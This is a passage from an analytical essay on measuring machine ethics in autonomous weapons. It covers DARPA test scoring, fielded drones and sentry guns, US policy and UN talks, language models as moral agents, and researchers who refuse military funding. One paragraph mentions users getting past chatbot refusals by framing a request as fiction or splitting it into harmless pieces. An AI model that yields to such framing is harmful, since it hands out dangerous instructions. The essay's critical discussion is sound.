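DARPA also wanted software to have "test ports", where testers could read the information a program uses to reach a decision. Without them, testers could not distinguish a drone that held back because a family was nearby from one that failed to detect its target.

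### One scenario at three levels of difficulty

Diller and colleagues rate the "ethical tension" in a scenario from 1 to 5. A drone search for an object in an open field on a clear day rates 1, and a search for it among clutter in the rain rates 5. These two examples differ only in how hard the object is to see, although the team also varies the number of bystanders. DARPA had listed more plainly ethical complications, including civilians nearby, changes to the rules of engagement, poor communications and deception by the enemy.

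The following invented scenario shows how such complications might build up. A drone has orders to find an enemy radar truck and mark it for attack.

| Difficulty | Situation | What the drone has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The truck stands alone in open desert, and the radio link works. | Identify the truck and mark it. |
| Medium | The truck is at the edge of a village, with people walking past. The link keeps dropping. | Notice the people, estimate the danger to them, and wait if it is too great. |
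| High | The truck is in the yard of a clinic and has a red cross painted on it. According to the drone's briefing, the villagers have left, but they are still there. | Detect that the briefing is wrong, hold off, and record why. |

The hardest version of a test scenario starts from a false assumption. The New Republic quotes an instruction to test systems "when initial assumptions are broken or found to be in error". Suppose a drone treats everyone in a village as a fighter because its briefing says no civilians are there. It will make no mistakes while the briefing is correct, so testers can find the flaw only by making the briefing false.

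Peggy Wu, a research scientist at RTX, told the magazine that doubt in a machine is more like probability, and that the amount of computation grows very quickly. A drone might start with a 95% probability that the village is empty and lower it each time it detects someone without a weapon. Somebody would still have to decide how low the probability must fall before the drone stops treating the village as empty.

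Simulators suit this kind of test because the testers know what is in the scene. Diller and colleagues can also replace the drone's camera data with perfect information or deliberately degraded information. If a drone with perfect information still marks a truck that has people around it, its vision did not cause the error. Arkin's simulations supplied only correct facts, so they did not allow this comparison.

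### How a drone earns its score

Diller and colleagues built a scoring system in which each observable has a difficulty between 0 and 100, depending on the scenario. The team tabulates the factors that make the task harder. For recognising vehicles, these are hours from solar noon, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. Each factor has its own difficulty rating, and the lowest rating becomes the observable's difficulty. In the team's example, light rain rates 20 and the other factors rate higher, so the difficulty is 20.

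The drone passes if it does the task often enough, for instance if it recognises the vehicle in half of the camera frames in which the vehicle is in view. It then earns the difficulty as its score. For some observables, the team adds a small adjustment:

`s = d + 4 × (x − τ)`

Here s is the score, d is the difficulty, x is the drone's measured performance and τ is the threshold for passing. With a difficulty of 20 and a threshold of 0.5, a drone that recognises the vehicle in 75% of frames scores 20 + 4 × 0.25, or 21.

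If the drone fails an observable, that observable gets no score, but the failure lowers a separate figure called confidence, the share of observables that the drone passed. The score for a behaviour or key attribute is the lowest score among the parts that the drone passed.

Because a drone's readiness score is the lowest difficulty among the observables it passes, failing one can raise the score. In the team's worked example, a drone passes three observables with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, so it scores 30 with 100% confidence. In a second run it fails the one worth 30. The lowest difficulty it passes is now 50, so its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls to about 67%. Over both runs it averages 40, with 83% confidence. A drone that passed everything twice would have scored 30, so quoting the readiness score without the confidence figure would make the worse drone look better.

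The difficulty rating uses the lowest factor as a precaution, so that a drone can't earn a high rating on a test that was easy in some respect, but this can also hide real difficulty. Under the team's table, a drone that recognises a vehicle from 6,000 metres in the thickest fog and heaviest rain listed earns only about 10 points if it does so at solar noon.

The team tested the system on a simple program that flies a four-rotor drone to a suspected location, searches the area and reports enemy equipment such as a mobile radar. The 215 simulated set-ups differed in the direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, and how many civilians were present and how close they were. The drone recognised civilians, enemies and objects well, and it usually completed its mission. But its confidence figure for not marking targets near bystanders was low, even in the easier set-ups. Diller and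 colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

The warning is useful because a test of mission success alone would have missed this. It is not very surprising, though, because the team's conditions for identifying a target all concern the certainty of the identification: how confident the detection is, whether the drone has observed the object from several angles, and whether the label stays the same from frame to frame. None of them concerns who is standing next to the target. A harder test of the benchmark would be to have it rank two drones that both have rules about bystanders but apply them differently.

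### Consistent scores and correct scores

DARPA also set targets for the tests' coverage and repeatability. Coverage is the share of scenarios a test can score, and repeatability is how often it gives the same score to scenarios that differ only slightly. The targets were 80% coverage and 68% repeatability in the first phase, and 95% for both in the second. A third measure, compactness, shows how far a team can reduce the number of inputs while keeping 90% of its earlier coverage and meeting the second-phase target for repeatability. A test that needs 40 inputs where it once needed 100 has a compactness of 2.5. DARPA left the target for compactness open.

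DARPA describes repeatability as returning the "correct" level, but its example measures how often the scores agree. If 30 of 50 similar scenarios get the same score, repeatability is 60%. A test that gave all 50 the same wrong level would reach 100%. Stable scores make sense for the variations DARPA mentions, such as switching from infrared to radar, but other small changes should affect the score. If a child walks three metres into the blast radius, the scene looks almost the same, but the drone may no longer be allowed to fire.

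DARPA could only check whether a score is correct by comparing it with something outside the test, most obviously the judgement of its ethical advisers. The advisers review the results, but none of the three targets requires a test's scores to match their judgement.

### Weighing one value against another

Even with a good measure of each value, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each one. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, tried to derive these weights from simulation data. They work at the University of New South Wales and acknowledge funding from the US Defense Department, but do not name ASIMOV.

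One example uses invented figures for an autonomous weapon in two scenarios. Force protection, which stands for the military advantage of attacking, averages 15 in the first scenario and 8 in the second, while proportionality averages 4 and 10. Each scenario's total is the weighted sum of its averages, and a higher total means the scenario is more suitable for using the weapon.

| Basis for the weights | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Total, scenario 1 | Total, scenario 2 |
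|---|---|---|---|---|
| How each value's variability is spread across the scenarios | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| How that spread compares with the other value's | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| How far that spread departs from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

Using an expert's expectations reverses the ranking. Akay and colleagues take this as evidence that human judgement matters in such tests. It is also evidence that the choice of formula can determine where an army should use a weapon.

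None of the formulas measures how much a value matters morally. The researchers explain that if casualties are high in every scenario, they vary little and should therefore get less weight. This is sensible for choosing between options, since a harm they all share gives no reason to prefer one, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to attack at all. Akay and colleagues assume that a commander has already approved the scale for each value, so that the size of the scale reflects the value's importance, but this leaves the hardest part of the problem to the commander.

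The formula that uses an expert is even stranger, because it gives a value more weight the further the simulation departs from the expert's prediction. The expert was nearly right about force protection and less accurate about proportionality, so proportionality got a weight of 0.93. If the expert had predicted proportionality exactly, its weight would have been zero.

Akay and colleagues add that an autonomous system could use the same approach to decide whether to fire at a target. A method for scoring decisions can easily be adapted to make them, even if DARPA is right that ASIMOV develops no algorithms for weapons.

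### In the Moment and the choice of whom to match

DARPA had already tried another way to measure difficult decisions. Its In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, dealt with medical triage, in which a medic with too little time and too few supplies decides whom to treat first. Experienced medics disagree about such cases, so there is often no right answer to score an algorithm against. The programme instead described decision-makers by attributes such as their willingness to take risks, and measured how closely an algorithm's choices matched a given human profile. DARPA planned to show triage professionals sets of decisions, without revealing which came from people and which from software, and ask which decision-makers they would be willing to delegate to.

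One published result came from *Language Models Are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024). Arslan Basharat of Kitware worked on both that paper and the drone benchmark. The team wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and moral desert (the idea that some patients deserve treatment more than others). They found that describing an attribute in the instructions given to openly available language models could steer the models' choices towards it without retraining.

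This shows that software can imitate a type of decision-maker, but not that the type is a good one. Malle and Scheutz's definition of moral competence had the same weakness. A hospital might reasonably accept several kinds of medic for triage, but an army can't accept a drone whose decisions closely match a ruthless officer's, because the laws of war limit what any officer may do.

ASIMOV's approach is better suited to weapons in this respect, because it scores behaviour against a standard that doesn't depend on whom the machine resembles. In the Moment was more open about disagreement, whereas an ASIMOV readiness level of 50 doesn't show that two conscientious officers might have ranked the scenarios differently.

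### Whether anyone can measure ethics, and who should try

Peter Asaro, the philosopher who worried that robots would make wars easier to start, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative". He argued that people develop moral character over a lifetime, partly by making bad decisions and learning from them, and that this differs from software practising something billions of times.

Asaro's objection is a good one against training a moral agent by repetition, but ASIMOV doesn't train anything. A driving examiner can judge whether a learner stopped at a crossing without measuring her character. The objection is stronger against a numerical scale of ethical difficulty. A decision may be agonising because every option wrongs someone, and fog doesn't make it more agonising. A table of rain, fog and altitude is useful for showing when software is likely to make mistakes, but that is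 a different kind of difficulty.

Rebecca Crootof, a professor at the University of Richmond and a visiting scholar at DARPA, defended the programme by saying it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. She did not claim that DARPA believed one could. T. J. Klausutis, who manages the programme, told DARPA's news service that nobody knew whether the goal was "even possible".

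That is a reasonable defence of an experiment, provided the experiment can give a negative answer. An erratic or incomplete test could fail ASIMOV's targets, but a consistent and thorough one would meet them even if it measured the wrong thing. The New Republic suggested that DARPA's leaders may have expected a dead end, because they split the work among several teams. The split is weak evidence, since DARPA had planned multiple awards from the start.

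Some applicants were more concerned about who would write the test. A philosopher from a rejected team complained to the magazine that DARPA was paying Raytheon to work out the ethics of weapons Raytheon would make. When the reporter asked Asaro whether he worried that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he replied that "they do anyway". If so, a published test would at least let outsiders see the terms.

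The complaint also leaves out the government team that evaluates the contractors' work, though that team represents the weapons' future buyer. Replacing engineers with philosophers would not remove the conflict of interest, because the philosophers would also depend on DARPA for their next contract. Baker's project shows that the programme did not exclude the humanities.

Who controls the details of the test may matter more than who holds the contract. Diller and colleagues let the end user adjust the tables that convert weather, distance and other conditions into difficulty. An army could make a weapon look more capable by assigning a higher difficulty to conditions it already handles well, or make a planned use look easier by assigning a lower difficulty to the conditions involved. Having an outside body check those tables would be a better safeguard than changing the contractors.

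*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which deals with language models that support commanders' decisions, makes a more modest case for benchmarks. It treats behavioural tests as necessary but insufficient. The tests can reveal biases before deployment and help train operators, but they cannot settle questions of moral responsibility or human dignity, or fully predict what a system will do in real conditions.

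Jeremy Davis, a philosophy professor at the University of Georgia who had also applied for ASIMOV funding, feared that soldiers would justify a killing by pointing to what the computer told them. A readiness score could give officers a similar excuse, but it could also make them easier to hold responsible. If a commander read the bystander results for the drone that Diller and colleagues tested and sent it over a crowded village anyway, it would be hard to argue that no one was responsible for the deaths that followed.

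## Autonomous weapons in use and the rules that govern them

No army is publicly known to have fitted a weapon with Arkin's governor or anything like it. While researchers worked on such software, arms companies sold machines that can find a target, follow it and in some cases attack it without human approval. If the 2008 Navy report was right that moral machines would first be used in war, some sign of this should be visible in these weapons.

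### A sentry gun on the Korean border

Samsung Techwin, which made surveillance equipment and weapons, presented the SGR-A1 sentry robot in 2006, and South Korea began trials of armed sentry robots in the demilitarised zone in 2010. The SGR-A1 has day and night cameras, a machine gun, a loudspeaker and a microphone. Its software is designed to detect movement, distinguish people from animals, and track the targets it selects. The robot can also request a password and sound an alarm if the answer is wrong.

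Samsung maintained that a human operator gives the order to fire. Its engineers also described an automatic mode in which the robot could fire by itself, but there is no public evidence that South Korea has used it. In the normal mode, the robot selects what to show a soldier, who decides whether to shoot. In automatic mode, a person would make the decision much earlier, when an officer switched the mode on.

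According to early descriptions, the robot could also recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender. This is the nearest thing to a moral component in any of the weapons discussed here, because surrender changes whether the robot may shoot. But the software detects only a posture, so it would miss a wounded man who can't lift his arms, even though he has the same legal protection.

Most of the restraint on the gun comes from its placement in a border zone where the army presumes that anyone present is an enemy. That presumption is sometimes false. In 2012 a North Korean soldier who wanted to defect crossed the border fences unnoticed and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks. A robot in automatic mode might have shot him unless he had known the password or put his hands up in time.

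### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone made by the Turkish company STM. It carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it hits its target. It became famous in 2021 through a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo on that country. Several news outlets took the report as the first record of a drone attacking people on its own.

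In 2020, forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, were retreating from the area around Tripoli. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft, or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, had hunted down their convoys and soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

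The panel did not describe a particular attack by a Kargu-2, name anyone who died in one, or present evidence that a drone was in autonomous mode when it struck. Its sentence about retreating soldiers also covers remotely piloted aircraft, so it does not establish which kind of weapon hit them. Its statement about programming describes only the drones' capabilities. STM's chief executive later said that a Kargu cannot attack unless an operator presses a button, although the company had advertised the drone's onboard image recognition and machine learning. Both could be true, since a drone could recognise a truck and still wait for a person to approve the attack.

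If the panel was right that someone used the autonomous mode, that person would have chosen the area, the launch time and the kind of target, and the drone would have selected which truck or group of soldiers to hit. Neither STM nor the panel has published anything to suggest that the drone would have taken likely harm to bystanders into account. Retreating soldiers are still lawful targets, but wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting are not, and a program that recognises trucks cannot determine which of them a truck is carrying.

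### Drones in Ukraine that lose their link

Small attack drones in Ukraine usually carry a camera, and a pilot steers using the video. Jamming often cuts the radio link as the drone approaches its target, as do hills and buildings when it flies low. Developers responded by adding a small onboard computer that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. The software stores that part of the image, finds the same pattern in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the centre, even if the link fails.

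The software in these drones steers and tracks the vehicle in the image after the pilot has decided that it is a lawful target and worth attacking. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a weapon autonomous only if it is capable of "independent target selection". A munition that pursues a target designated by a person does not qualify, even if it delays its attack until the right moment. By that standard, most of these drones are not autonomous weapons. The exception is when the tracker loses one vehicle and mistakenly locks on to another that resembles it.

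A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres to its target. During that time, the driver of a targeted vehicle may climb out with his hands up, or an ambulance may stop alongside. A pilot who still had the video feed could turn the drone away, but a drone that is only tracking a pattern of pixels will continue, because no part of it makes moral judgements.

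Lin and colleagues had a similar situation in mind when they argued that poor communications would force machines to make moral decisions. Communications did fail on a large scale, but the engineers had the human decide a few seconds earlier instead of giving the drone any judgement of its own. Both armies also kept the pilot in control throughout by flying drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, which radio jamming can't affect.

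Some Ukrainian developers say their drones can also search for targets unaided, but outsiders can seldom check such claims. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters reporting, mentions concern about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but adds that these weapons differ in their degree of autonomy.

### What restrains the weapons instead

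None of these machines judges an attack, so restraint has to come from people and the conditions they set for the machines' use.

One way to reduce the risk to civilians is to limit the class of target. Israel's Harpy circles over an area and dives at radar transmitters. Air-defence radars are rarely civilian, so the Harpy is unlikely to aim at a civilian even though it can't recognise one. It may well kill people standing near the radar, because the limit restricts only what it aims at. The method works much less well for a class like "armed man", which in some places includes farmers and policemen.

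Limits on time and area also reduce the risk of wrongful attacks. For example, a drone might search one district for military trucks and mistake 5% of civilian trucks for military ones. If three civilian trucks enter the district every hour, the drone will meet one on average in a 20-minute search, so the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.05. In a two-hour search it will meet six on average, and the expected number rises to 0.3. A commander who chooses the shorter search therefore cuts the expected number of wrongful attacks by a factor of six without changing the software.

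Human authorisation is the most familiar restraint on autonomous weapons, but its value depends on what the person knows and how long they have to decide. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should now include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that strikes. If the definition covers only the drone, an officer who spends a few seconds approving each target on a list counts as having selected them. An army could then describe the strikes as human decisions even though software had largely chosen the targets.

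Weapons are tested and legally reviewed before they reach the battlefield. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, states must check whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined that treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers reviewing a rifle mainly need to know what the bullet does, but for a weapon that picks targets, they need to know how often it picks the wrong ones, and where. They rely on tests for this information, so the quality of the tests limits the quality of the legal review.

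### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy. The department revised the directive in January 2023.

The directive separates autonomous weapon systems from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A Ukrainian drone that follows a truck its operator has marked would be semi-autonomous. The 2012 version prohibited such a weapon from choosing new targets if it lost its communications link.

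Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) recounts that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. This reasoning has some merit, since a gun that shoots down missiles at sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town. But the vagueness would also make it hard for an outsider to show that any weapon had broken the rule.

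Other requirements are more definite. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming fire. Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

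The directive neither prohibits nor permits any particular type of weapon, according to Lawfare, and only determines when one needs extra review, though people often mistake it for a ban. Tan thinks a natural reading of the policy is that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The two accounts are compatible, because a weapon that nobody has approved is unauthorised without being forbidden. But officials could change this by approving a single weapon, and the public might not hear of it. Tan notes that the Pentagon has never directly said it is not deploying such weapons.

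A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders do not know whether officials have ever rejected a weapon, so they cannot tell how restrictive the process is.

Tan also shows how the word "specific" can be hard to apply in practice. In one example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a human selected, or how far the commander who approved the first plan would answer for an unlawful strike. Human Rights Watch had also criticized the definitions in the 2023 version, although it welcomed the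 added design constraints and review requirements.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. No published update had been found by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

Recent US policy mostly favours speed. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers" to military AI, though it also demands rigorous testing and keeps commanders accountable. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* gives the command until 1 October 2027 to reach initial operational capability, or a basic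 working level. In another memo, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth asks lawyers to review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of getting the information they need, and tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. Fast reviews are easier to defend for weapons that shoot at drones than for weapons that shoot at people, and the danger is that the shorter timetable becomes normal for both.

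There is some evidence that the Pentagon does not always follow its own principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, which questioned the officials in charge of ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office that helps teach staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The principles are also guidance, unlike the directive.

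### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties make decisions by consensus, so any one government can block them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on one before the treaty's review conference in Geneva that November.

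According to Khaama Press, about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. A compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend its legal form. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that this could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

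Earlier rounds had already discussed draft text, but the mandate to develop the instrument itself is new. The countries that blocked negotiations can also block the result. The alternative is to negotiate outside the convention. The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote, and one of its committees had approved a resolution in October in which, by the Red Cross's count, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Campaigners secured the 1997 ban on landmines in a similar way, outside the convention. A treaty made that way could set a standard, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out, which might include the main makers of the weapons.

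The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under this proposal, neither the Korean sentry gun nor a Kargu-2 sent to hunt soldiers could use its automatic mode. A drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked would probably stay legal. The proposal would not require weapons to contain moral software, because it would not allow a machine to choose a person to kill.

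### Did cars and chatbots get there first?

Driverless cars reached the public while armies were still running trials. Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. Driverless-car software typically predicts where nearby people and vehicles will go, generates many possible paths for the car, and gives each path a penalty. A likely collision adds far more to the penalty than a late arrival, and the car takes the path with the lowest penalty. Whoever sets the penalties makes moral choices, such as how much delay is worth a slightly wider gap around a cyclist.

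Germany wrote some of these choices into law in 2021. If an accident is unavoidable, a driverless vehicle must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If it can't avoid endangering someone, it must not weigh one life against another by personal characteristics, such as age or sex. These moral rules for a machine's behaviour apply to taxis and delivery vans.

Language models have a stronger claim. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had already trained the model to refuse some harmful requests. Usually, people first write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Other people then compare pairs of answers, and a second program learns from their choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. Developers use those predictions as a reward to train the model further. In December 2022, Anthropic, another AI company, published a variation in which the model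 criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles. Within a few years, hundreds of millions of people were using models trained in ways like these.

The design combines written principles, which Wallach and Allen would call top-down, with learning from examples, which they would call bottom-up. Lin and colleagues favoured this kind of hybrid for military robots, but companies developed this one for a product they sell to the public.

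### Whether these count as artificial moral agents

A language model fits the loose definition of an artificial moral agent fairly well. Suppose a parent deciding whether to lock the medicine cabinet asks how many painkillers would be dangerous. The parent should get a plain answer, but someone who asks the same question just after writing that they want to die should get a different one. A well-trained model can often respond differently to the two, in wording that no engineer wrote in advance. It can also justify its response when asked, which was Moor's preferred test.

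The first argument against this view is that the behaviour breaks easily. Users have persuaded models to give forbidden instructions by presenting the request as fiction or by splitting it into harmless pieces, much like the criminal who divides a murder among several robots. This suggests that the model has sometimes learned what harmful requests look like without learning what makes them harmful. The justification a model gives may also have little to do with what produced its answer. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could say that a refusal is a safety feature, which a company installed to avoid legal trouble if a user poisons someone. Himma, who requires consciousness and free choice, would see little reason to ask whether the model is a moral agent.

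The evidence that the model can be tricked is weaker than it looks, because con artists also deceive people with good morals, and a detector can sometimes fail and still count as one. Calling the model's behaviour a safety feature is partly a choice of words, as it was for the sentry that holds its fire when it detects a child. The model differs from a lift door because it has to sort requests about medicine, fraud, fireworks and ex-husbands, while the door responds to only one kind of obstruction. I would count the model as an artificial moral agent in the loose sense, although not a very reliable one.

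Driverless cars are a more doubtful case, since in Moor's terms they are mostly implicit ethical agents. The engineers and the German parliament have done most of the moral thinking, and the rule against weighing personal characteristics works by preventing the car from considering them.

### Was the prediction right?

The forecast that machines would first receive moral decision-making in the military was wrong on the public record. The definition used makes little difference. If the standard is full moral agency, no machine has met it, in war or elsewhere. If it is explicit sensitivity to moral considerations, language models were the first to have it on a large scale. If any built-in safeguard counts, cash machines and cockpit alarms were in use long before the Korean sentry robot could recognise raised arms. Secret weapons programmes might change this conclusion, but an army with a working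 moral weapon would have good reason to publicise it.

The prediction is more convincing as a claim about need. A drone that loses its link for 18 seconds may keep flying towards a man who has just surrendered and kill him, a more final mistake than a chatbot ordinarily makes. Armies have so far accepted this risk or reduced it with measures such as cables, shorter missions and a narrower range of targets, which are cheaper and easier to test than moral software. These measures will look less adequate if armies start using drones that search for people on their own.

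Lin and colleagues were right that armies would want autonomy, but they assumed that armies would also want moral constraints built into their machines. A company has reason to build refusals into its chatbot because the public will be angry if the chatbot helps a poisoner. An army already has officers, lawyers and courts martial to restrain its members, and a weapon that might refuse an order is a problem for the chain of command. The 2026 memorandum is consistent with this, since it requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It doesn't mention refusals trained into a model before delivery, but officials could well regard those as a way of preventing use. Lin and colleagues expected military inventions to spread to civilian life. Moral constraints may instead spread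 from civilian to military use, as armed forces buy commercial models that already have them and then have to decide how many to keep.

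## Benjamin Kuipers and the refusal of military money

Researchers can also try to influence what armies build by declining to help. In January 1947 *The Atlantic* published a letter in which Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, refused to send one of his wartime papers to an engineer at an aircraft company. He expected the company to use it for guided missiles, and said he did not intend to publish any more work that could do harm in the hands of militarists. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA at MIT, urged his colleagues to ask who wanted their results. He pointed out in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that the Navy hoped to use speech recognition to control ships by voice. He later argued that since nobody could build modern weapons without computer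 specialists, the specialists had the power to refuse. David Parnas, a software engineer, had no objection to defence work and had long advised the US Navy. But in June 1985 he resigned from a $1,000-a-day panel on the software for President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence. The software would have to work the first time, in a nuclear war that nobody could rehearse, and Parnas did not believe that anyone could make it trustworthy.

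### From cognitive maps to cruise missiles

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who taught at the University of Texas and then at the University of Michigan, has refused military money since the late 1970s. He gives his reasons in an essay, *Why Don't I Take Military Funding?* They go back to the Vietnam War, when he was a student at Swarthmore College and applied for conscientious objector status. According to *A Focus on Trust*, Mackenzie's profile of him in the college's magazine, he decided that he would go to jail if the draft board turned him down. The board accepted his application, and he did two years of civilian service in a psychology department at Harvard. In 1975, as a graduate student at MIT, he joined the Quakers, who have a long pacifist tradition.

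Kuipers's doctoral research was on cognitive maps, models of how a person or robot learns the layout of a space from what it senses while moving through it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded his postdoctoral year. The only sponsors he found for further work were agencies that wanted cruise missiles able to find their own way to a target, and he resolved never to take military funding again.

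Kuipers, a pacifist, refuses military money even for projects that he considers good. He told Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, that there was "certainly" virtuous research among the work that military agencies fund. He still refuses the money because he regards his refusal as a testimony, which "has to be clear and visible to be useful". For Quakers, a testimony is a belief that a person makes public by living according to it. His colleagues can understand a flat rule at once, but if he accepted Navy money for a medical project and refused it for a missile, they would have to study his list of grants to learn where he stood.

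Kuipers also argues in the essay that nonviolent ways of resolving conflict protect a country better in the long run, because military action that harms civilians creates new enemies. There is some evidence that it does create them. Horgan, in *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, cites a report by scholars at Stanford and New York University which concluded that American drone strikes in Pakistan had helped armed groups to recruit. This evidence falls far short of showing that a country can do without armed forces, and most of Kuipers's colleagues would not make that claim.

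Kuipers paid for his laboratory with civilian grants. His papers acknowledge the National Science Foundation, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the state of Texas. These grants were usually smaller than DARPA's, which can support a large team with full-time programmers. For several years he also gave up mapping, the subject he had trained in, and studied how doctors reason about a patient's body when they lack exact measurements. This led to his best-known work, on predicting how a system could behave from facts as loose as "the fuller the tank, the faster it drains". By 1991 he was publishing on robot maps again.

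Kuipers supervised 32 doctoral students at Texas and five more at Michigan, according to Mackenzie, and he chaired his department at Texas. His career shows that a computer scientist can succeed without military money, but not how often this happens, because alumni magazines don't usually profile researchers who refused such money and then failed to get tenure. For new graduates, the temptation is often a salary rather than a grant. Responsible Statecraft quotes Cameron Davis, a 2021 engineering graduate of Georgia Tech, who knew many people uneasy about defence work but said that high pay "drives a lot of your moral disagreements with defense away."

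### One algorithm with two users

Suppose a roboticist is developing an algorithm that builds on Kuipers's maps. It lets a machine navigate without satellite signals by recognising places and remembering how they connect. A fire brigade could use it to send a robot into a collapsed station and get it out again, and an army could use it to guide a missile after the enemy has jammed the satellite signals. DARPA offers her $1 million to develop it and allows her to publish the results.

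The offer is realistic. From 2018 to 2021, DARPA ran a competition for robots that could map and search tunnels and caves, and it said both soldiers and emergency workers would benefit.

Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's crimes, made the case to engineers for refusing military money in a 2012 article, *"Just Say No" to Drones*. His case depends more on the wars in which armies use robots than on the robots themselves. Like Asaro, Sparrow thinks that robots make wars easier to start. Because engineers can't reserve their work for just wars, he argues, they have to consider how the government that pays them has used force and whether they want to make it easier for that government to do so again.

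On this argument, the roboticist should ask where her country's missiles have landed over the past 20 years. An algorithm that defeats jamming would make the next attack cheaper and more likely to succeed, so she has a reason to refuse the grant if she thinks many of the earlier attacks were wrong. That reason is weaker if her country is fighting off an invasion, since her government did not choose the war. It is also weaker if the missile builders would get the algorithm from her published papers regardless of who funded the work.

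### Project Maven and five reasons for caution

In *Epstein, Project Maven, and Some Reasons to Think About Where We Get Our Funding*, the roboticists Bretl, Righetti and Madhavan (2019) want their field to consider a wider range of reasons. They start with Jeffrey Epstein, the sex offender whose donations to the MIT Media Lab led to its director's resignation, and then turn to a military example.

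The deputy secretary of defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military operations. Its first task was to detect and classify objects in drone video, so that analysts would have less footage to watch. Google took a contract for this work without telling the public or most of its employees. After reporters revealed it, the company said the technology was only for non-offensive uses, because it flagged images for a human to review. Bretl and colleagues call this claim absurd, since analyzing drone video is a key step in choosing whom to kill. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the project. Leaked emails then suggested that a fairly small first contract could grow to $250 million a year. Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Horgan, a science journalist who teaches at an engineering college, called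 the decision an "act of moral leadership" and repeated the phrase in Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*.

From the two cases, Bretl and colleagues draw five reasons to think carefully about a source of money.

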